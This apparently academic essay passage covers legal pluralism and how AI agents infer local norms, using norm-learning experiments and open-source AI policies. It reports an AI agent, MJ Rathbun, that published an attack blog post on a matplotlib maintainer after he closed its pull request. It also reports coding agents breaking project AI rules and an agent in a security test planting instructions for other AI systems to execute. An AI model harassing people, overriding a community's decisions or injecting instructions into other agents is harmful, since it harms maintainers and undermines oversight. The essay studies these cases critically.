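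In their draft, Klabbers and Palombella apply the same idea to AIDS medicines. Lawyers can treat access to these medicines as a question of patents, health, human rights or even security. If patent law produces an unacceptable result, people will argue that it was the wrong law to start from.

The court in Kadi probably did not follow the method that Klabbers and Palombella recommend. They credit it with pioneering the effort to do justice in individual cases, but they also say that it ignored international law by honouring EU law, and they suggest that protecting individuals helps the EU win public support. The court itself said that it was reviewing only the EU regulation and was not challenging the resolution's primacy in international law. It seems to have been applying the rules of its own legal order more than weighing the rules of several. The three-month delay is the clearest sign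 of a compromise, because it kept the sanctions in effect while the EU arranged a fairer procedure.

The judgment also put pressure on the Security Council. Years of criticism from UN human rights bodies had done little to change how the Council listed people, but European courts could now seriously weaken its sanctions. Kadi's litigation was probably the main reason the Council created an ombudsperson's office in December 2009 to examine requests for removal from the list. Contractors and jobbers in the dress trade bargained with legal rights in much the same way.

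### What counts as a just outcome

In their draft, Klabbers and Palombella see courts moving towards putting the individual first, if necessary against the interests and legitimate rights of others. In Kadi's case, this favours the person whose assets are frozen over the potential victims of a terrorist attack. The potential victims are individuals too, but they cannot appear in court because nobody can name them in advance. Putting the individual first also helps little when both parties are individuals, as in a land dispute between two Chagga farmers.

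In the draft, Klabbers and Palombella concede that the theory lacks a working concept of justice. They present the theory mainly as an explanation of what courts do, and it would be wrong if courts systematically failed to do justice in cases where several orders apply. The missing concept is a serious problem because nobody can test the explanation without deciding which outcomes were just.

In the published introduction, Klabbers and Palombella recommend the approach more openly and argue that judges can manage without a complete theory of justice. They say that no such theory would win general acceptance and that adopting one would prevent judges from considering the ideas of justice already present in the conflicting claims. This defence is reasonable, but two judges could follow the procedure carefully, reach opposite results and have no agreed way to decide who was right.

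In *Legalising inter-legality*, a review of the book, Neil Walker (2022) regards the attempt to give a sociological idea specifically legal content as innovative and says it adds a new normative dimension to the understanding of legal pluralism worldwide. But he also stresses how little any single juridical idea can contribute to understanding global justice and injustice. The Kadi judgment supports this caution, because the judges could insist on a fair procedure for one man but could not change which countries sit on the Security Council.

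### Beyond the courtroom

Klabbers and Palombella include other officials who decide cases somewhat as judges do, and think regulators and lawmakers increasingly face the same overlaps. The method can also work at village level. When the executive officer on Kilimanjaro stopped Paul's sale of his mother's garden, he gave some weight to both claims. He upheld the family's custom but still wanted the buyer to get his money back.

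Klabbers and Palombella's method covers fewer rules than Moore's account because it requires each norm to be valid within its own legal sphere, though they leave open what counts as a legal order. The method would almost certainly exclude the custom of giving presents to production men. Anyone who wanted to weigh that custom against labour law would first have to decide how much weight a custom deserves merely because people enforce it.

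Judges also have safeguards that most people lack. They hear both sides, give reasons and normally have no stake in the outcome, while a contractor deciding whether to exceed the limit on hours for a rush order stands to profit if he does. He can still use part of the method by listing the rules that apply and considering how his workers, the union and the jobber would each describe the situation. This may improve his decision, but it does not give him a judge's authority to set a rule aside.

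Some scholars would not trust even judges with so much discretion. The legal scholar Marc Amstutz had earlier proposed that national judges create European private law. Nickel objects that this makes judges into kings, whereas Santos wanted to expose official law to challenge, and argues that such disputes belong in public procedures potentially open to everyone. Nickel's criticism applies less to Klabbers and Palombella because they confine judges to positive law, but they still leave the final choice to the judge.

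People outside the courts often have to act before any judge has weighed the norms. Mason points out that law sets standards in advance and also judges conduct afterwards. If Kadi had asked a bank employee to release his money in 2007, she would have had to answer while the regulation was still in force. Even if she thought the sanctions unjust, she could still have had good reason to refuse, because she had not heard the evidence and a court was already considering his appeal.

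## How an AI agent can infer which rules are in force

The bank employee in Kadi's case could look up the regulation that froze Kadi's money. A newcomer to a New York dress shop could also have looked up the union contract, but it would have misled them about the hours people worked. An AI agent, an AI system that takes many steps on someone's behalf, such as to repair software, can face the same difficulty. Many agents run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. That training may cover widespread customs, but it is unlikely to cover those of one workshop or online forum.

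Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and several colleagues study this problem as "normative competence", which an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute defines as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions. An agent that works out that contractors give presents to production men has learned an effective rule and the possible penalty for breaking it, but it must decide separately whether to give the presents.

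### What an agent can observe

An agent can learn about rules from four kinds of evidence, and each can mislead it:

| Evidence | Example from the dress trade | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The limit on hours in the union contract | People may ignore the rule or use it only as a bargaining counter |
| Conduct | Workers stay late during a rush | A habit or a shared interest can look like a rule |
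| Sanctions | An examiner sends back more of a contractor's dresses | The penalty may come late, out of sight or without a reason |
| Members' explanations | A contractor says his presents are a matter of friendship | People may be embarrassed by a custom or have an interest in the answer |

Explanations matter because the same conduct can have different causes. If everyone in an office leaves at six, they may have a rule against staying late, or the last bus may go at ten past. An agent could ask whether anyone would mind if a colleague with a car stayed until eight. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of groups of language models playing a game about contributing to a common fund, similarly argues that researchers have to measure what the members expect of each other, because behaviour alone does not identify a norm.

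### Updating an estimate with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the rule is in force ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

In an invented example, a sign in a shared workshop forbids food at the benches. Most posted rules in similar workshops are in force, so the agent starts with an 80% probability that this one is too, or odds of 4 to 1. It assumes that people punish 60% of breaches if the rule is in force. If it isn't, they still punish 5%, perhaps because somebody dislikes the person eating.

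The agent then sees someone eat at a bench without any consequences. This had a 40% chance of happening if the rule is in force and a 95% chance if it is not, so the agent multiplies its odds by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. The estimate drops to 63%. Four more unpunished breaches lower it to 41%, 23%, 11% and finally 5%. The whole calculation is:

0.8 × 0.4⁵ / (0.8 × 0.4⁵ + 0.2 × 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.0082 / (0.0082 + 0.1548) ≈ 5%

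Next, the agent sees someone punished for eating. Punishment is 12 times as likely if the rule is in force as if it is not (0.60/0.05), so the estimate rises to about 39%. One punished breach nearly cancels out three unpunished ones.

These results depend on the agent seeing every punishment. If it notices only half of them, it should expect to see a punishment after 30% of breaches when the rule is in force and 2.5% when it is not. Five breaches with no visible punishment then lower the estimated probability that the rule is in force only to about 43%. In the dress trade, for example, a production man could punish a contractor weeks later by sending the next style to another workshop, and an agent that watched only the workroom would miss it.

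The calculation also treats the five breaches as separate pieces of evidence. If the same popular person ate at the bench five times in front of the same easygoing supervisor, the agent has learned much more about the supervisor's attitude to that person than about the rule.

### Rules that people keep in reserve

An AI agent that counted breaches to infer which rules were in force would misread the union contract in the dress trade. It would soon conclude that the limit on hours no longer applied. But the union agent could still enforce that limit, and his leniency was valuable because he could.

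The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only two possibilities, that people regularly enforce the limit or that it is dead. The agent needs a third, that the union agent keeps the limit in reserve and enforces it only against contractors who have fallen out with him. Suppose the agent divides its original 80% into 50% for regular enforcement and 30% for a rule in reserve, leaving 20% for a dead rule. It then sees five unpunished breaches, all by contractors on good terms with the union agent. Such breaches are as likely to go unpunished under a rule in reserve as under a dead one. The estimates become about 1% for regular enforcement, 59% for a rule in reserve and 39% for a dead rule.

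Regular enforcement is now very unlikely, but the odds between the other two possibilities are still 3 to 2, as they were before the five breaches. Fifty more breaches of the same kind would not change them. To distinguish the two, the agent needs a different kind of case, such as a contractor who exceeds the hours after quarrelling with the union agent. If that contractor is punished, the estimate for a rule in reserve rises to about 93%, using the same 60% and 5% rates as before.

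An AI agent can seldom wait for such a quarrel, but it can look for signs of what people fear. The contractor's presents to the union agent were one sign, since the contractor would have had little reason to give them if the union agent had nothing to withhold. A frank contractor could also have explained the arrangement. Such evidence is hard for an AI agent to get because people rarely write these understandings down and may not admit to them.

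### Sanctions from several orders

An act can break the rules of several orders at once, and any of them may respond. If each responds independently, the chance of at least one sanction is 1 minus the chance that none responds. With q for each order's chance of responding, this is:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)

Suppose a merchant fails to pay a supplier. There is a 2% chance that a state court will penalize the merchant, a 30% chance that the trade association will, and a 60% chance that other merchants will, for example by refusing credit. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one sanction is 1 − 0.98 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 73%. An agent that considered only the court would estimate 2%.

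The formula fails when one order's response depends on another's. If the association and the court act only in cases where the other merchants have already refused credit, the chance of at least one sanction falls to 60%. If each order stays out of any case that another has taken up, the chance can be as high as 92%, the sum of the three. The separate chances of 2%, 30% and 60% are the same in either case, so an agent also has to learn how the orders' responses depend on each other.

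Earlier cases suggest that such connections are common. Paul's kinsmen on Kilimanjaro asked a state official to enforce their custom, so the state's response depended on the kinsmen's. In Mueda, the district court and the community courts divided cases between them, which should make it less likely that both would punish the same person. Where orders mix, the number of sanctions may be unclear. For example, a village executive officer told an old widow's kinsmen to meet, and they made a relative responsible for her. An agent could attribute that decision to the lineage, the state or both, but if it counted the decision twice, it would overestimate the pressure on the relative.

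### Inferring rules from conduct alone

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) applied Bayes' rule to a whole set of possible rules at once. Their programs collected apples in a simulated orchard. The apples grew back more slowly as a nearby river became polluted, so some of the programs had to clean it. Three experienced programs followed five rules, such as a ban on taking apples from other programs' territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and had to work out, without any punishments to learn from, which of 68 possible rules they were following.

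The newcomer assumed that the other programs were seeking apples but followed some shared set of rules. For each possible rule, it calculated how likely their moves would be if they took that rule into account when planning. When a program walks past ripe apples on someone else's land, a ban on taking them becomes more probable, because the program would otherwise be likely to take them.

By the end, the newcomer had found an average of 83% of the real rules across 13 runs. Earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions of steps. But the newcomer had accepted roughly 13 rules when there were five, and only 32% of those it accepted were real.

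The newcomer wrongly inferred that moving about was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty. The cleaners had kept the river from getting that dirty, so the newcomer had never seen anyone move about in those conditions. It also missed the farmers' duty to pay their cleaners in apples, giving it an average probability of only 40% after 300 steps. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed. A Chagga father with many sons and little land might likewise give an observer the false impression that a duty which is hard to fulfil does not exist.

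The program made a third mistake because it updated its estimate for each rule separately, as considering every combination of 68 rules would have taken far too long. If the cleaners started work when the river was 30% dirty, their behaviour also seemed to support a rule that they should start at 40%, and the newcomer often accepted such overlapping rules together. A better method would let one rule "explain away" the evidence for another. This is especially important where several orders apply. If a dress shop closes on Saturdays, the owner may be observing the Sabbath or following a union rule, and evidence that he is devout should make the union rule less likely.

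### Learning whose rules people follow

Where there are several authorities, a newcomer has to find out which of them people obey. Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast have argued that stable rules need something that classifies acts as punishable or not, such as a chief, a council of elders or a court, and people willing to punish. For most of history, ordinary members of the group have done the punishing, so they need a shared classification to agree on whom to punish. Hadfield and colleagues call these arrangements "normative infrastructure".

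*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent could find the real authority in an invented farming village. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announced which fruit everyone should harvest. The other villagers were programs with fixed behaviour that criticised anyone who picked the wrong fruit. The agent, a newcomer that ran on the language model GPT-4, knew only that it should "be a good citizen".

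The researchers gave some newcomers an extra component called a normative module. Before each action, the module prompted the language model to judge whether the villagers would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. It then gave more weight to chieftains whose judgments matched the villagers'. In one experiment, the village had a single chieftain whom everyone ignored, and the villagers criticised people who obeyed. With only one other villager, newcomers with the module still often obeyed the chieftain, but with five they almost entirely stopped. Newcomers without the module went on obeying much of the time. In a second experiment with several chieftains, all the villagers followed the same one, and newcomers with the module followed that chieftain's orders at least 90% of the time.

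This is a useful safeguard against legal centralism, since the agent does not assume that whoever issues official orders is in charge. However, the researchers ran each trial only three times, and the task was easy because the villagers often named the rule in their criticism and all followed the same authority in everything. On Kilimanjaro, people followed the lineage on one matter and the party on another, so an agent would need a separate set of weights for each kind of matter.

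### Learning from sanctions

Two recent experiments used more difficult sanctions. In *NormGym* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues, including Hadfield, placed a newcomer in small simulated places such as a café, a post office and a clothing shop. Each place had a hidden rule about where to walk, when to move, how to queue or who could use which seats. The researchers made up 50 arbitrary rules so that a model could not recall them from its training. The newcomer had an errand, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. It shared the room with five to nine other characters, at least one of which broke the rule. A red cross appeared over anyone who broke the rule.

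The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the rule. The researchers then locked its final guess and gave it new errands. A run counted as a success only if the newcomer finished the errand without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule. The best human performances on 25 of the rules averaged 88%, which shows that the tasks are solvable but is not a good estimate of how a typical person would do.

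The models learned mostly from their own punishments. Their guesses improved less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others act without punishment. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody was allowed to come within a certain distance of members of another group. It then saw other characters do this 173 times without receiving the red cross that NormGym immediately gives for every breach. A single such case was enough to rule out the guess, but the model changed it only after receiving a cross itself. The human participants mostly reported learning by watching others, or by both watching others and making their own mistakes.

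An agent that learns only from its own punishments has to break rules to discover them. This may be harmless in a simulated café, but an agent placing orders in the dress trade could lose a business partner with its first mistake. Training did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from other characters' behaviour.

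In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), another experiment by Hadfield's group, a newcomer could improve its answers to difficult exam questions by discussing them with two other language models. Those two followed one of 48 invented rules, such as including a certain symbol in every message or writing "brimble" for "because". If the newcomer broke the rule, they sanctioned it by replying only "No response." People, too, often avoid or exclude an offender without saying why.

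A newcomer that only kept a record of its last ten discussions almost never learned the rule, even with a leading model. Adding a component that looked for rules and edited the newcomer's messages helped considerably, though results varied widely between models and kinds of rule.

The researchers then gave the other participants personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case the rule was to include a particular symbol, while individual participants also habitually used a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The newcomer's description of the rule required all four. The more reliably the models followed the real rule, the more they tended to copy the habits too. Children also copy pointless actions, but less so when copying has a downside. The models did not become more selective when the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced wordy habits, such as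 writing a sonnet before answering. The best model's accuracy and its rate of following the rule both fell by more than half.

Li and colleagues found less copying. They retested eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly, this time giving all the other characters an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and its success rate stayed at 100% for six of the eight. The difference may come partly from the sanctions, since a red cross marks a particular move while silence could be a response to anything in a message. The eight rules were also easy for the model to begin with.

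Neither experiment let the newcomer ask anyone about the rule, though many people would do that first in a new job. The results therefore measure how well models learn from watching and from mistakes. A model that could ask a colleague might do much better.

### Written rules and past decisions

A written rule doesn't help an agent that never reads it. Many open-source software projects have rules about contributions made with AI. Some ban them, and others require contributors to disclose the use of AI, run certain checks or leave certain steps to a human. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) asked four agents to fix 106 real problems from 49 projects. They gave the agents each project's files and recorded which ones the agents opened.

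When the software did not automatically show agents the relevant rule, they opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 runs. They broke the rules in 248 runs, in 242 of them without having opened the file. The rules are hard to find partly because projects keep them in different places, such as a guide for contributors or a form that people fill in when they submit a change.

Agents also don't always follow the rules they read. When Yang and colleagues put a project's ban on AI contributions directly into the agents' instructions, three of the four agents still never refused to contribute. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a similar test, found that agents whose code worked broke an average of 7.7 of the 22.6 project policies that applied to a task. Giving them the policies reduced this only to 6.6. An agent's conduct is therefore poor evidence of what it has inferred.

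An agent that has read every rule may still not know how people apply them. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) observes that the written rules of Reddit's communities rarely capture all the criteria their moderators use. Past decisions can fill some of this gap, as they did for Pospisil among the Kapauku. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that can measure how much of it they fill. It pairs each of 13,371 rule-breaking comments from 1,989 Reddit communities with an acceptable comment from the same discussion, and a model has to say which rule, if any, a comment broke.

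Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, used this test to compare written rules alone with written rules plus past decisions. They tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read ordinary text but answer by choosing from a list. In the six largest communities, Jev chose correctly 52.7% of the time with only the written rules, and 65.1% of the time when it also had the five most similar comments from the same community and the moderators' decisions on them. The improvement came almost entirely from comments that broke a rule. Jev identified the broken rule in 62.3% of these, up from 37.1%, and cleared about the same share of acceptable comments as before.

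Past decisions helped Jev even more with Facebook's 41 policies on hate speech, raising its accuracy from 29.4% to 51.6%. But they did not help Laya in the six Reddit communities, so models differ in how well they use precedents. The task is also still hard. On the official test, which covers many more communities, Jev was right 53.6% of the time with both kinds of information, and the best score for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 57.7%. Always answering "no rule broken" would score 50%.

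Moderators' decisions mostly show what a community rejects. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise what a community values. Models had to distinguish comments with very high vote scores from those with ordinary or low scores, using 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. The best language model working from instructions ranked a valued comment above a lower-scoring one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small models trained separately on each community's comments averaged 74%. Without special prompting, the language models missed more than 80% of the valued comments, including inside jokes and accounts of personal experience. They seemed to apply a general idea of quality rather than the community's own. The gap may now be smaller, because the language models tested, GPT-4o and two smaller ones, are well behind the best current models,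 and the comments date from 2016 and 2017.

### Looking for exceptions

An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by testing its guesses before it relies on them. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that does this for software projects. RepoNorm collects possible rules from a project's documents and from patterns in its code. For each rule, it records what the rule requires, which files it covers, when it applies and what exceptions it has. It then searches the project for cases that contradict the rule and, if necessary, checks the project's change history.

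In Jinja, a program for producing web pages, RepoNorm found that several functions return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list. Its first candidate rule was that every function that turns a list into a single value should do the same. But the function that adds up a list returns zero, and the one that joins text returns an empty text. RepoNorm therefore narrowed the rule to functions that pick one item from a list, such as the first or the largest. It also found that the functions for the largest and smallest items rely on the same code, so it did not count them as two independent cases.

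The researchers checked a sample of the rules that RepoNorm had accepted and found that 86% were correct. They also tested agents running on three different models on 121 programming tasks. Agents given RepoNorm's rules complied with the projects' rules 7% to 11% more than agents without them. The increase was 32% to 45% for requirements about how to submit a change, such as adding an entry to the project's list of changes. Agents easily miss these requirements because the code works without them. In one Jinja task, an agent's code passed all 171 tests, but the agent had left out the required entry.

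Recording conditions and exceptions would also have helped in the dress trade, where the limit on hours had unwritten exceptions. Such rules are unusually easy to discover in software projects, which keep a record of nearly every change. The dress trade left few records of its understandings, so an AI agent would have had to ask people about particular cases, as Moore did on Kilimanjaro. It would probably have learned most by asking what happened to the last contractor who quarrelled with the union agent.

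## Which rules an AI agent should follow when they conflict

A coding agent may find project rules that conflict with instructions from its operator, the person or company that deploys it. An agent called MJ Rathbun was in this position in February 2026, when it offered code to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python.

### The dispute over a beginner's task

Volunteer maintainers look after matplotlib and decide which changes to accept. Anyone can propose a change by opening a "pull request" on GitHub, which hosts the project. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun opened one for a small speed improvement that the maintainers had labelled a "good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request because the agent's website described it as an AI agent and the task was meant for people.

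In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he found the possible improvement himself and spent longer describing and measuring it than it would have taken to make the change. Maintainers do this to let new programmers learn on a low-risk task, and he thought the effort was wasted on an AI agent.

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and prejudice, and linked to it on the pull request. Willison (2026), in a note also called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the agent then published an apology but kept contributing to other projects and blogging about them. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

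The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent's instruction file included directions to have strong opinions, push back if people tried to intimidate it, and champion free speech. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me", according to a statement preserved in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

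The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh believes this, but Willison points out that an operator could easily prompt an agent to write such a post. Whether the operator ordered the attack affects how much blame they deserve, but it matters less for what the agent should have done, because an agent also needs some way to respond to such an order.

### Five sets of rules for one pull request

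| Source of the rules | What it required | Who could respond to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright law | Contribute only code that the project may lawfully use | The copyright owner, through a court |
| GitHub's terms of service | Use the account within the platform's limits | GitHub, by restricting the account |
| Matplotlib's AI policy | No posting by bots or agents | Maintainers, by closing the request, banning the user or reporting the user to GitHub |
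| The maintainers' customs | Leave beginners' tasks to beginners, and ask for an explanation before attacking a decision | Maintainers and other contributors, by withdrawing goodwill |
| The operator's instructions | Find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and answer comments | The operator, by changing the instructions or shutting the agent down |

These rules have different kinds of backing. GitHub can enforce its own terms without a court. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GitHub confirmed that AI agents had broken those terms during an AISI security test in July 2026. What counts as policy rather than custom also changes. Matplotlib's AI policy in February 2026, quoted in an email by Golin (2026), banned posting by bots but did not mention "good first issues", which are tasks for beginners. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now says that maintainers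 will close AI-generated pull requests for these issues.

Only the operator's instructions called for opening the pull request. The law allowed it but did not require it, and the policy and the customs prohibited it. Prohibitions alone cannot conflict, because an agent can obey all of them by doing nothing, so the conflict arose from the operator's instruction to act. MJ Rathbun could have skipped the task and reported that matplotlib did not accept contributions from agents, which would have left no one much worse off.

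Doing nothing would have been riskier if the agent had found a serious security flaw, because silence could have harmed people who used the software. Even then, the agent could have told the operator, who could have checked the finding and personally reported it to the maintainers.

### State law first

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers design AI systems to comply with the law, broadly as if the systems were people. For example, a system would follow a rule against fraud even if the rule did not legally apply to it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025), one of the main works behind this position, goes further and proposes changing the law to impose duties on AI systems themselves.

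The main argument for putting state law first is its legitimacy. In a democracy, people can vote for legislators, comment on proposed regulations and read a court's reasons. They have little say in the documents that AI companies write to guide their models, and none in an operator's private instruction file. Law is also detailed, because courts have had to apply it to real disputes. When a legislature amends a statute, the standard for a law-following agent changes too, although developers must still make sure the agent learns of the change.

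Suppose that MJ Rathbun had made matplotlib faster by copying a function from another library whose licence did not allow it. The operator wanted successful pull requests, and the maintainers might never have noticed the copying. The library's author would have lost out without being part of the conversation. An agent that put law first would have checked the licence and left the function out. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, another Python project, warns that AI-generated code may infringe copyright and makes the person who submits it responsible.

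The law helps much less with the rest of the case. No statute reserved the task for beginners. The blog post may have been lawful as well, since calling someone prejudiced is often closer to an opinion than to a false statement of fact. The agent would also have had to work out whose defamation law applied. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the places where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. Some of these are hard to establish when the operator is anonymous.

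Kolt and colleagues accept that law leaves many questions open and describe legal compliance as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI. They also suggest borrowing from agency law, which requires people who act for others to stay within the authority they were given and sometimes to ask for clarification. An agent built on this model would have checked with its operator before attacking a stranger in public. But a duty to ask achieves little if the operator has already told the agent "dont ask me".

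The instruction to champion free speech shows how an operator can misuse a legal idea. The operator's file cited the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts the government. The amendment does not entitle anyone to have a pull request accepted, so Shambaugh did not violate it by closing one.

### The developer's ranking of instructions

Companies that develop AI models already rank the instructions their models receive. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, sets out a "chain of command" that ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then the user's. Kolt and colleagues note that the Model Spec also requires compliance with applicable law. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, revised in January 2026, compares an operator, such as a business that deploys the model, to a fairly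 trusted employer. It says the model should follow an operator's reasonable instructions within limits that Anthropic sets, and should be considerate towards people who have no authority to instruct it.

An agent needs some ranking of this kind even if it always obeys the law. Many ways of improving software are lawful, and the operator who pays for the agent is normally entitled to choose among them. A ranking also protects the operator from strangers. If an agent obeyed every comment on a pull request, anyone could take it over by writing one. During AISI's test, one agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and carry them out.

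A ranking can protect other people from the operator too. If the developer puts a ban on harassment at the top, an operator's instruction not to back down would never justify harassing someone. The developer can also correct a great many agents with one change, whereas maintainers have to deal with each agent as it arrives.

This protection failed in the matplotlib case. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when people ask for one through the companies' websites, but this agent wrote one. The operator was switching between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent did, and each could limit only its own model. The agent could also edit its instruction file, so the rules it followed in February may have differed from the ones its operator first wrote.

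A more basic difficulty is that the maintainers had no place in the chain of command. A model that ranks only its developer, operator and user would treat Shambaugh's refusal as information from an outsider. The refusal should not have the force of a general order, because he had no right to decide what the agent did elsewhere. But he and his colleagues did have the right to decide what entered matplotlib, whoever had sent the agent.

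A developer could easily add a rule that its models must respect such decisions. The agent would then use the ranking to determine whose decision counts, and the project would determine what that decision is. This would also weaken Kolt and colleagues' objection about legitimacy, because the maintainers, who had no part in writing the developer's document, would keep control over their own project.

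### Acting appropriately in each community

Leibo and colleagues (2025) compare society to a patchwork quilt of communities with different norms. On this view, an agent should try to act appropriately in each community instead of applying one set of values everywhere.

Open-source projects do differ in what they accept from AI:

- webpack's *AI Usage Policy* lets contributors use any tools they like, provided that a person reviews the result before asking others to look at it.
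- NumPy also requires contributors to disclose their use of AI, and it does not let them use AI to speak for them in discussions, except for translation and grammar.
- silx's *Policy on generative AI* forbids AI on tasks marked as easy, because their value lies in a person learning by doing them.
- Numba's *AI Tool Use Policy* bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, but allows review tools that people choose to use and that keep a person involved.

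Projects also copy each other's policies. NumPy based its policy largely on SciPy's, and silx follows NumPy's. In his email, Golin proposed that the developers of NuttX, an operating system, adopt matplotlib's policy almost word for word. An agent moving between these projects would therefore meet some rules repeatedly, much as the Reddit study found that certain groups of forums shared norms. Under all four policies listed above, a human is expected to take responsibility, so an agent that knew nothing about a new project would have good reason to expect the same there.

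People in a community often know about drawbacks that outsiders cannot see. Neither a legislature nor an AI company could have known that this speed improvement was more useful as a lesson than as finished code. The maintainers knew because they had set the task. They also had to review whatever was submitted, in their own unpaid time.

MJ Rathbun mainly argued that maintainers should judge the code and not the coder. This has some force, since users benefit from better software whoever writes it. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog post. However, the argument works only if the sole purpose of a contribution is to improve the code. This contribution was also meant to teach a newcomer, which an agent's pull request could not do however good the code was.

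A local custom can also be indefensible. If maintainers habitually ignored contributors with foreign-sounding names, an agent sorting pull requests could learn the custom accurately and would help them discriminate by following it. Appropriateness therefore needs a limit from outside the community. Anti-discrimination law could provide one in a workplace, but it may not cover a volunteer project. If it doesn't, the agent would have to rely on its developer's rules.

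Members of a community sometimes disagree about its norms. One participant in the NuttX discussion thought the ban on bots went too far, because AI could prepare explanations for reviewers, especially for non-native English speakers. Golin replied that help with wording was fine but fully automated pull requests were not. An agent that arrived during the vote would have had no settled norm to follow, though it could have waited for the result.

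In the matplotlib case, an agent can combine the three positions by treating the law as a limit on every action, letting the project decide what it accepts, and letting the operator choose among the remaining options. Under these rules, MJ Rathbun would have skipped the beginners' task and prepared a different improvement for its operator. The operator could then have checked the code and submitted it to a project that accepts AI-assisted work. This would have been slower than letting the agent run by itself, but would still have tested whether an agent could write useful scientific software.

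### A workplace that ignores the limit on hours

The combination is harder to apply when the community's custom breaks the law. Suppose a workshop employs ten people, and the law limits each to 48 hours a week, but everyone works 60 during a rush. The manager asks an AI agent to draw up the usual rota for an order that needs 600 hours of work by Saturday. Nobody has ever complained, and no inspector has visited in years.

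An agent that only tried to fit in would assign everyone 60 hours. It would be right that the 60-hour week is the effective rule, but the workers' silence does not show that they agree to it, any more than it did in the New York dress trade. Local appropriateness is at its weakest as a guide here, because the most powerful people had the most influence over what became normal.

The answer a developer's ranking gives depends on what it puts first. If the law ranks above the operator, as in the Model Spec, the agent should refuse to plan the illegal hours. If the operator comes first in everything except grave harm, the agent might draw up the rota. Neither ranking gives a reason to prefer it to the other.

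An agent that put law first would plan 48 hours for each worker, or 480 in all, and tell the manager that this was 120 hours short of what the order needed. It could then suggest lawful alternatives, such as hiring three temporary workers for the week or delivering late. At 80 hours of work a day, the missing 120 hours would take another day and a half. Suggesting alternatives is more useful than just refusing, and the manager may not have considered them because the 60-hour week had become routine.

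There is a serious argument against such strictness. Kolt and colleagues point out that legislators often write laws expecting officials to enforce them only partially, so perfect compliance by AI systems could have effects nobody wanted. They give the example of a self-driving car that obeys the speed limit even in a medical emergency. In the dress trade, workers who stayed late during a rush received pay in the slack season, when there was nothing to sew. If an agent ended the long weeks, a contractor might also end the slack-season pay, which could leave the workers worse off.

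For now, the manager can still get around the agent's refusal by writing the rota by hand. The workshop can depart from the law when someone there is prepared to answer for it, and a court can hold that person responsible. This answer will become less convincing if agents take over nearly all scheduling, because a refusal by every agent would amount to the perfect enforcement that Kolt and colleagues worry about. Legislators would then have to write the exceptions they had left to custom.

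Wide use of agents could also remove one reason for breaking the limit. A workshop that obeys it may lose orders to competitors that do not. If all of them used scheduling agents that kept to 48 hours, none would win orders by exceeding the limit. This would work only if workshops could not easily switch to an agent that allowed longer hours, so it might require a legal duty on developers or employers.

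Refusing to break a law is different from enforcing it against others. The agent can decline to plan the hours, and explain why, without reporting the workshop to an inspector. Like the train passenger in Griffiths's example, it should begin with a polite reminder, especially since it may have misunderstood the law or missed an exemption.

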